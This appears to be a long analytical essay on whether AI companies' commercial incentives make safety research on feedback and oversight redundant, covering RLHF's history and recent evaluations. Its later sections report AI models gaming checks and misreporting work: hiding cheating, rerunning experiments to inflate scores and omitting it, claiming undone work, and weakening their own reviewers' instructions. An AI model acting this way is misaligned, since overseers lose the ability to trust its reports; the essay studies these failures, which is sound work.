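Delaney and colleagues tried to measure how companies divide their safety research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into the category that fitted it best. The largest category was enhancing human feedback, with 31 papers, or 39%. Only one paper was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety techniques work on it. None of the papers were about controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

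The feedback category includes debate and experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as well as RLHF, so the 31 papers were not necessarily all about making chatbots pleasant. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods close to RLHF, which would benefit them sooner and more reliably, and to invest less in speculative ones such as debate. They also expected little growth in company work on model organisms, and thought progress there might be slow without outside funding.

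This supports giving Project A a much lower *p* than Project B, but a count of papers is a rough measure. A paper can represent two months' work or two years'. Companies also have a reason to keep their most profitable discoveries from competitors, so the count probably understates their work on feedback. The count ends in July 2024, and companies may since have moved into areas they used to neglect.

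Strauss and colleagues later counted papers up to March 2025, but their count doesn't update the 39% because they added Meta and Microsoft and defined safety and reliability research much more broadly. They found 383 papers from the companies and 795 from six American universities. Consistent with the earlier findings, company research had increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, a category that includes training with human and AI feedback. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with a group of high-stakes problems that includes persuasion, misinformation, hallucinations and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

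The commercial argument depends on companies noticing what goes wrong when people use their products, and the 4% is only weak evidence that they don't. The figure for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%, and companies can study their failures without publishing anything. They have the records of how people use their models, which outsiders mostly lack. A company that finds an embarrassing fault has good reason to correct its grader and say nothing, so these counts are better evidence of which subjects companies are willing to discuss than of which faults they fix.

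### Should safety researchers leave it to them?

The comment that predicted companies would make superhuman supervision a top priority once it became tractable appears both under Krueger's post and in LessWrong's *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. Dan H is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks. The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* describes Hendrycks as executive director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and other users question Dan H about both roles.

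*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* complains that the alignment teams with the most computing power work mostly on scalable oversight, even though it speeds up AI, unlike other safety research. It makes an exception for supervision of specifically human values, such as judging what is good for people's wellbeing. It argues that other researchers will pursue general accuracy relentlessly and "we don't need to help them".

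A lot depends on his condition that companies will act once the problem becomes tractable. Delaney and colleagues' forecast fits this, since a company that wants quick and likely results will wait until a method looks ready. Somebody still has to make the method ready, and sometimes that happens without help from safety researchers. Rubrics, for example, became practical partly because ordinary AI progress produced models good enough to write and apply them. But when a method first needs years of unrewarding experiments, a company's willingness to adopt the finished method is no reason to expect it to pay for those experiments.

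Critch made a similar argument about preference learning. He pointed out that the advertising industry has always needed to know what people want, so he did not think the subject would become neglected. He also expected companies to use the research mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them things. He thought success in alignment would also bring powerful AI into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties to govern it.

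Critch didn't judge research areas by commercial interest alone. He expected interpretability, the study of how to make an AI system's reasoning understandable, to be almost as crowded as preference learning by 2030, and gave it a neglect score of 2 out of 10. But he scored it 8 out of 10 for helpfulness because he thought it would help governments and rival institutions hold AI systems to account. His low score for preference learning therefore depends a good deal on how he thought people would use it. A reader who disagrees with him about that could accept his forecast of commercial effort and still value the research more highly.

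Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 summarization project, later discussed the question with Critch. He argued that companies weren't yet working very hard on alignment, so a few people could make a big proportional difference. He also argued that if a lot of investment was coming, early research and training would affect how much it achieved, because fields are hard to expand quickly. And if AI progressed fast, companies that started late might not have time to catch up.

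Christiano's other reason was that buyers may be content with a misaligned system. If the system appears to do a good job, keeps the board happy and passes the best audits that people can understand, nobody has a commercial reason to demand more. Companies could then spend years improving feedback without making it good enough for safety.

Critch answered that his advice was for the next person with Christiano's concerns, not for Christiano or others already working on alignment, because companies still needed people to do that work. He thought a newcomer would do more good by studying ways for many people and AI systems to share control, since that affects what the owners of AI will want it to do. He said he would reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, which he thought unlikely.

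Christiano's claim that few people were working on the problem no longer holds for general graders, which many groups now publish on. His argument about early investment is also weaker there, although it still applies to parts of the subject with few researchers. His point about satisfied buyers is as strong as before, because it doesn't depend on how many people companies employ. The payroll customer complained, but the client with the mistaken strategy report would not have, and the company might have taken that client's satisfaction as evidence that its grader was working.

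## How long companies waited to use human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented test of the claim that companies would have developed better feedback methods anyway. People worried about long-term risk did much of the early work on RLHF, and companies later used it to build very successful products. Several of the people involved have since argued in public about how much difference they made.

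### From a 2015 post to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano says he first wrote about RLHF in 2015, when most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to prove them wrong partly to interest people in the problems that come next, such as how to judge work that the raters can't follow.

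He started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and considered a cautious first version, in which a program would stand in for the human raters. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. In the resulting 2017 paper, AI agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments.

Applying human feedback to language models took longer. In mid-2017 Christiano built a prototype with Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, but language models were then too weak for the prototype to look promising. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI, intending to start with RLHF and move on to debate. His team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, about a year later than Christiano had hoped. Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the summarization paper followed in 2020. By then Christiano thought the method was ready for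 products. Other OpenAI staff did the product work, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in early 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

OpenAI took about four and a half years to get from the first paper to a product, even though it employed the inventors. Much of that wait had little to do with neglect, because until GPT-3 reached outside developers in June 2020, no company had a general-purpose language model that many people would have paid to use, however good its training signal. Counting from that release, the wait was about nineteen months.

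Other companies got RLHF largely from the same people. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes Irving's move to DeepMind. He helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF in 2022. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff, trained its own assistant with RLHF in the same period. WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, led directly to ChatGPT, which one person on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT also had a safety rationale. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and according to Ngo, this attracted several researchers who cared mainly about alignment.

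### A year, a few weeks or a few days

People have tried to estimate what would have happened without some of this work, but they have imagined away different parts of it:

| Who guessed | What they imagined away | What would have come later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2021 | Christiano's leadership of the summarization project | A comparable paper, by a year or so |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI, by a few days |
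| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI, by 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI, by 8 to 16 weeks |

The guess in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and Christiano's guess about his own work can both be right. A paper can appear a year earlier than it otherwise would have and still barely change when powerful AI arrives, if the method isn't what limits AI progress or if others would have caught up quickly once it was.

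Christiano called his figure a wild guess. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. Over four years, 0.3% is a little over four days, which agrees with his "few days". The figure covers only his own work and leaves out Irving, Amodei and everyone else who worked on RLHF for similar reasons. It also combines RLHF with the training of early language models. Christiano considered the language model work a better argument that safety researchers had done harm.

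That distinction has some merit, but the two were hard to separate in practice. RLHF needs a model good enough to be worth correcting, so its researchers had a reason to want bigger models. Ngo reports that Amodei justified scaling up OpenAI's language models partly on these grounds, with Irving's support, and that Christiano opposed it internally. A funder who paid for "RLHF research" in 2018 would have paid for some of both.

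Christiano added his "few days" estimate long after publishing the post, partly in response to comments by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka had objected to the post's claim that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

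Christiano first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, partly because he and Habryka were counting different things as investment. Habryka meant all spending on AI in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, which he put at $200–500 billion. ChatGPT would then have added 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the new money would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI spending, since more of it would go directly towards very general AI. That would turn one or two weeks into three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks came from other effects, including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

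By the end, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differed by a factor of four to eight, which Habryka didn't think was enormous. They still disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT had caused a shock because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought some investment forward by a few months but added little. He suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT brought forward and by how long, which seems a better question than how many dollars it was "worth".

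### If RLHF was so valuable, why was nobody else doing it?

Christiano maintained that someone would have used RLHF eventually. OpenAI used it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have adopted it once it did. If companies had not adopted it, he expected the reason would have been that some cruder method worked just as well.

Habryka answered that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built an RLHF pipeline in that time. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years. Cotra was already writing about how to get good health advice out of GPT-3 in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. A year and a half is closer to the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The correction strengthens Habryka's argument, because if rivals had longer to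 build their own version and still didn't, it is harder to believe that RLHF was about to happen anyway.

Sparrow is a counterexample to Habryka's claim about other labs, because DeepMind built it before ChatGPT came out. But Irving led it, so it fits Habryka's later, narrower version of the claim, in which he asked for an example of an RLHF team that didn't trace back to Christiano's circle. Google's LaMDA, a chatbot from early 2022, did not use RLHF.

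He also described an argument he had often heard before ChatGPT, including, as he remembered it, from Christiano. If RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, the argument went, people who wanted to sell them would already be working on it. Hardly any were, so RLHF probably didn't remove such an obstacle, and safety researchers could work on it without speeding up AI very much. ChatGPT then became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

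Whether this refutes the argument depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate examples of good dialogue. He gave more credit to the chat format and to how easily the public could try ChatGPT. Habryka's first comment called RLHF roughly the only difference from GPT-3, but the underlying model had also improved a lot.

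The most direct comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022 that shared an improved base model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using RLHF with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference was modest. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another commenter found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better. Because 002 had also learned from human ratings, the comparison mostly tests whether the reward model and reinforcement learning added much to a simpler use of the same ratings. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have had without human feedback.

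Ngo sides with Habryka and cites a result from InstructGPT, in which raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo describes the larger model as one that had already learned from good examples, but he added that description to OpenAI's sentence. If the comparison was with plain GPT-3, the result would not test Christiano's alternative. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model had been trained to please the raters who then judged it. Ngo conceded in the comments that correcting for this could shrink the advantage considerably.

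Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took it as showing what happens when a company makes do with the next best method after RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another forum user's guess, and Christiano thought the model was simply badly trained. It repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested a compromise, that imitation gives roughly as many good answers as RLHF but prevents fewer terrible ones. Comparisons of average quality wouldn't show that difference, but it would matter a lot to a large company with a reputation to protect.

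Nobody has isolated RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success. Even so, companies' lack of interest in a method seems to be weak evidence that it has no commercial value, because companies can't always tell in advance which methods will be profitable. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, seems to have misjudged RLHF while his own staff were building it. Ngo quotes him as saying that he didn't expect it to work on Sparrow because it seemed too easy, and that it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot.

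RLHF is a reason for funders to be much more careful about concluding that a project won't speed up AI because nobody else wants it. When nobody else is doing a project, a funder can easily conclude this, and also that the project will make a large difference.

### A long wait raises both the benefit and the harm

The longer companies would have waited to use the method, the more time safety researchers gain by acting early, and the more they bring forward any commercial benefit to companies.

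Suppose a method that companies would use lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if it arrives before people need it. As in the earlier example, that need is equally likely to arise at any time in the next ten years. If researchers develop the method one year before companies would have, that year has a 10% chance of mattering, so it lowers the expected risk by 0.1 points. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each year by which powerful AI arrives sooner adds one point of risk, because people have less time to prepare. The project then does more good than harm only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If companies would have taken three years longer than the researchers, the benefit is 0.3 points and the limit is almost sixteen weeks. But companies would also have three extra years of using the method, so it would probably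 bring powerful AI forward by more.

If both sides grow in proportion to the wait, the length of the wait determines how much the project matters but not whether it is good or bad. That depends on how much acceleration comes with each year of lead. For a one-year lead, Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks would fall under the limit and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would be well over it. (Both were guessing about the whole of ChatGPT, so RLHF's share would be smaller. With half of Habryka's estimate, the answer could go either way.)

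In the extreme case, AI progress stops until somebody finds a particular method. Finding it a year early then brings everything after it forward by a year, including the danger, so nobody gains any time to use it. A commenter under Ngo's essay argues roughly this about problems that companies can plainly see. Companies will have to solve them at some point, and the world gets the same amount of time with the solution whenever that happens. Another commenter replies that this is too strong, because a problem can be obvious enough for companies to work on it without being serious enough for them to stop and wait for a solution.

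The harm from RLHF may have been smaller than the number of weeks lost suggests. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were working to reduce the risk then. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, so investment would have come later and more suddenly. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up quickly.

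Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning. Safety researchers have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. If they speed up every input, none will be left to slow AI down. Progress now also tends to make later progress faster. One commenter defended the original argument by saying it was about the speed of the last and most dangerous stage, not the date powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI comes sooner, that stage may go more slowly because there will be fewer chips to run it on. That could be true, but it depends on how much investment in chips the early progress attracts, and after ChatGPT this was enormous.

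The benefit depends on what researchers do with the time. Christiano defended RLHF mainly as a first step. He argued that debate and similar methods also need a model to learn from an expensive judge, and that it is hard to interest anyone in the ways RLHF will fail before anyone has built it. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team made a related point in reply to Ngo. Without RLHF to compare against, a researcher who got good results from debate couldn't tell whether the arguing had helped or the results came entirely from the human ratings.

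Christiano had expected the next step, debate and methods that split a task into smaller parts, to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. By his own account, he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument that his work had made little difference, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited smaller models. Ngo goes further and says the next step essentially never came. If so, safety researchers gained much less from their lead than they could have, while companies used RLHF as soon as they had a product for it.

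### AI feedback spread much faster

In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Anthropic published its paper on Constitutional AI, a method that uses feedback from a model that judges outputs against written principles.

OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later. It had trained the model partly on scores from AI classifiers that used written rules to check whether GPT-4 was refusing the right requests. Three months is very little time to apply another company's method to a model of that size, so OpenAI had probably developed its version independently. The idea had been around at OpenAI for years. Christiano recalls discussing, during the early RLHF work, whether a good enough model could predict human judgments without any new ratings. Google used a method loosely inspired by Constitutional AI for its first Gemini models, which it released in December 2023. Rival developers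 therefore took at most a year to start using AI feedback, compared with about five years between the first RLHF paper and Sparrow.

By then, models had become good enough to act as judges, ChatGPT had shown that a well-behaved chatbot could make a lot of money, and companies that already had an RLHF pipeline could save money by replacing some human raters with a model. A safety researcher who invents a cheaper grader today should expect a wait closer to the second than the first.

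Neither case can be compared with a major AI company that developed in isolation from safety researchers, because there wasn't one. When someone at OpenAI said that another lab would build a chatbot if they didn't, the most likely alternatives were DeepMind and Anthropic. As Ngo points out, people concerned about alignment were building the chatbots there too, and some of them justified it the same way. Their combined effect could be large even if each of them was right that leaving would have changed little. If all of them had stayed out, companies might have taken another year, or another five, to arrive at RLHF.

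Adoption dates for RLHF and AI feedback can be compared only because companies adopted both methods. Debate has been around since about 2018 but has no adoption date, so an average of the two waits would leave out the slowest case. RLHF and AI feedback also improved things that a customer could notice within minutes of using a chatbot, such as whether it followed instructions or insulted people. Even a company that adopted AI feedback within months might take much longer to adopt a method that catches errors no customer would ever have found.

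## Where customers and companies cannot check the work

In the payroll example, the company could correct its grader because the customer soon noticed the mistake, traced it to the software and complained. This happens less often when the work is harder to check.

Suppose a manufacturer asks the same company's model where to build a factory. The model recommends Poland in a well-written report that misreads the rules on subsidies. The factory loses money, but this becomes clear only after three years. By then wages, energy prices and exchange rates have changed too, so the manufacturer can't tell how much of the loss the report caused. The AI company has also replaced the model. When the report arrived, the manufacturer could judge only whether it was convincing. If it chooses its next supplier on that basis, competition rewards convincing reports whether or not they are right.

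Or suppose an AI company asks the model whether the company's plan for keeping its next system safe is sound, and the model wrongly answers yes. Nothing may go wrong for months, just as if the plan were good. The first clear sign of the mistake could be the disaster that the plan was meant to prevent. Nobody can collect a thousand of these mistakes and train a model on them, the way an engineer can with payroll errors.

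### Overselling on long, hard tasks

Weak checking causes trouble even in programming. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes asking Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so it could do several things at once and stop partway through a job. The model added new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program running on the old ones. It built none of the stopping points and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary presented the leftover old code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it replied that it hadn't.

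In another case, Greenblatt had several AI agents work separately on raising a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging model didn't mention this, and he wasted time tuning the combined result. This model also acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked. On some very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

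A company would naturally have a second AI review the work. Greenblatt found that this helps, but that the reviewers are easily fooled. Some accepted a persuasive write-up even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. When a model wrote its own reviewer's instructions, it sometimes included a request for a less critical review. Using prompts and reviewers he designed for the particular problem, he solved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another. He doubts a general-purpose set-up would have done as well.

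This is mainly one user's experience, and Greenblatt couldn't always tell whether a model was misleading him or was confused. But judging by Anthropic's published assessments, he would have expected much better behaviour. He suggests that his tasks were unusual and that Anthropic had tuned the models too closely to its own measurements and its staff's everyday use. If so, a company can listen carefully to its typical customers and still not know how its models behave on unusual work.

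Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would have virtually disappeared. Both forecasts assume tasks as difficult for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work that is very hard to check.

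### What later models do

The year runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips to invent a better method for the later stages of training. It then compared their inventions with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The better invention achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

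Both models reported more than that. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If a score typically varies by about one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points too high. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

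Inc. Russia reported similar problems in a Carnegie Mellon University test of nine AI systems on 15 open problems in science. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the model described things it hadn't done. One sign of progress was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without violations, while six of the other systems had at least one violation in every paper. But GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. The ranking is therefore less trustworthy than the high overall failure rate.

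Newer models haven't steadily improved on this either. OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In a second post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in his *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that in an exercise with expert biologists, the model overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work.

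None of these tests repeats Greenblatt's tasks, but his 45% looks optimistic because models from November 2026 left out known obstacles. His 70% could easily turn out right, because it also covers cruder failures, such as stopping early for no good reason, where he was more confident of large improvements.

### Four ways a company might fix it

Whether a commercial fix also helps safety research depends on how the company does it. Greenblatt sketches four possible routes:

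| What the company does | What it does for hard-to-check safety research |
| --- | --- |
| Gathers good training data on checkable tasks that matter for building AI | Perhaps little, outside ordinary machine learning experiments |
| Makes AI extremely good at improving easily measured numbers | No help |
| Develops oversight methods for tasks on which people largely agree | Helps with parts of it, but far from enough to hand it over to AI |
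| Finds general methods that carry good conduct over to ungraded work | Probably solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

Suppose a company wants to use an AI to make training its models cheaper, and its safety team wants the same AI to assess safety plans. The company pays engineers to grade thousands of the AI's attempts to fix its training software, and the AI learns not to overstate how well a fix works. But nobody has graded its assessments of safety plans, and what it learned from fixing software may not carry over to them.

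On the second route, the company needs little good judgment. An AI tries ten thousand small changes, measures how each affects the cost of training, and keeps those that lower it, so most of its ideas can be bad. A safety team has no comparable number to measure, so the same AI is no use to it.

The third route involves oversight methods. For example, AI critics could help engineers find errors in long experiment reports, where careful experts would agree that something was an error once it was pointed out. Safety teams also write such reports and would benefit. But experts may still disagree, even after hearing every criticism, about whether an experiment on today's model is evidence about a much more capable one.

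The fourth route makes safety research on hard-to-check work look most redundant. If the company finds a way to train models to do an honest job in general, the safety team can use it without having to develop its own. Greenblatt thinks very strong methods of this kind might help even against scheming models.

A funder doesn't have to know which route companies will take. Imagine a Project C, which builds graders for very hard-to-check research. If companies succeed by the fourth route, C has a 5% chance of supplying a working method in time when they would have been too late, the same as Project A in the earlier example. If they take any other route, the chance is 60%. A funder who thinks companies have a 40% chance of taking the fourth route gets a *p* of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60%, or 38%. Even if that chance is 80%, *p* is 16%, about three times A's. These numbers are invented, and C's chance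 of working might be very low, since nobody knows how to grade such research well. But commercial incentives would have to be very reliable to make Project C as redundant as Project A.

Greenblatt similarly thinks commercial incentives might help a good deal but don't solve the problem, because safety will eventually depend on AI doing very confusing conceptual work without supervision, and companies have little commercial reason to prepare it for that. The incentives do make some oversight work less attractive because companies would have done it later anyway, such as teaching models not to oversell ordinary software. He recommends that safety researchers focus on making AI useful for conceptual research. For more ordinary problems, he thinks it more promising to persuade companies to move some staff from making AI more capable to making it less sloppy.

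He isn't very sure of this advice, because companies in a hurry may neglect even problems that cost them money. If nobody fixes those problems, he expects the result to be catastrophic. In that case, the ordinary work would be worth doing despite its commercial side effects.

### Why safety research is harder to check

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on his claim that safety research needs a kind of judgment that other AI research mostly doesn't need. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for this claim. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the early RLHF projects.

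Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. At each step, somebody has to combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company uses the model, including for safety research on the generation after it. They argue that this plan could end in disaster even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

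Scalable oversight research is hard to check partly because a company can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. It has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful model's behavior. By contrast, someone trying to make a model more capable can usually train it, measure it and try again.

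Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose five different safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five fail because they share a mistaken assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1 in 20. Each test can still have the same 20% error rate, so checking the tests one at a time wouldn't reveal that they can all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse, because agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes and can produce far more studies than people can check for shared assumptions.

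Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents' errors will be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

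Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may be too late to correct an error in a safety assessment, since a company could discover it only after releasing a dangerous model. They are replying to the point that science has usually corrected its errors eventually. For much of the nineteenth century, for example, physicists believed that an invisible substance carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

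That reply is probably too strong for small errors. If an AI exaggerates its work on a program, that gives some warning of how it might exaggerate the results of a safety test, and a company can learn from this without a disaster. But any judgment about how much one kind of failure reveals about the other is itself hard to check. The paper also shows how the plan could fail but doesn't estimate how often it would.

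Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Researchers could train agents on easier tasks and learn to predict what carries over, or they could improve the grading of the hard tasks themselves. They doubt that existing oversight methods, including debate, can handle evidence with shared errors. A company selling software has little reason to solve this fairly specific problem.

### Good experimenters, poor judges

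Two projects from August 2026 compare AI with experienced safety researchers, one on measurable problems and one on judgment.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. Each fault could be measured, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Some safety research can therefore already benefit from the AI skills that companies are building for commercial reasons, at least when someone has identified the fault and found a way to measure it.

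Models did worse at judging ideas in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based on questions drawn partly from 93 real ones. Groups of four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

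Much of the work went into getting the experts to agree. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time among the preferences that researchers still felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher's scores would match the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the time.

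The best model, Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 might have been guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might change both scores.

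The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. The 53% may be the more discouraging number for a company, because experts who often disagree give a poor training signal, and paying more of them to make quick individual judgments wouldn't fix it. Discussion helps, but it takes more of their time, and even then Baig and colleagues had to discard the closer calls, which are probably common in real decisions about research.

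Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of office work by giving them its own tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grading the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that calls for judgment. In one experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran, it set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

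A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a bad sign for companies that hope to use them as graders. But if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model improved from 65% to 82% in about a month. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so a few of them could account for much of the change. Even so, models may not remain poor at this kind of work for long.

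### Companies need judgment for their own research

AI companies now use their own models heavily, so bad research by those models harms them directly. If an agent presents lucky runs as a discovery, the company may spend a lot of money training a larger model with a method that doesn't work. Its engineers see the damage, understand the work and can change the grader. Greenblatt accepts that companies will have to solve much of this problem before AI can fully automate their research. A company that does so might end up with an AI that also judges safety research well.

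This is a good reason to expect progress on habits that harm any kind of research, such as exaggerating novelty or reporting results selectively. An AI that has learned not to hide repeated runs in a study of training methods may well not hide them in a safety study either.

This argument is less convincing for the hardest judgments, because companies trying to make AI more capable usually learn eventually whether their judgments were right. An engineer may have to guess whether a trick that works on a small model will work on one a hundred times larger, and experts may disagree. But the company then trains the larger model and finds out. It can record such guesses and reward the AI for those that turn out right. A safety researcher faces a similar question about whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model, but the company may have no safe way to find out.

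So a lot depends on whether judgment trained on the first question transfers to the second. The *TASTE* results show little sign of transfer so far, since models that lead on other tests did no better than chance, but 92 pairs are too few to settle the matter. Researchers could look for transfer more directly by testing the same models on ordinary machine learning. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers material for this, with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a major conference and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. If new models got better at judging those proposals but not safety proposals, that would suggest commercial progress wasn't carrying over. If they got better at judging both, Project C would look more redundant.

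Even if companies eventually close this gap, they may do so too late. Greenblatt expects them to hand most safety research over to AI soon after it becomes capable enough, probably in a great hurry. If they have fixed AI's judgment only on work they can check, it will already be speeding up the development of more powerful models while its safety research is still unreliable. Even if a company has a real incentive to fix the rest and does so two years later, it will have relied on bad safety research in the meantime.

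## When a model deceives its graders

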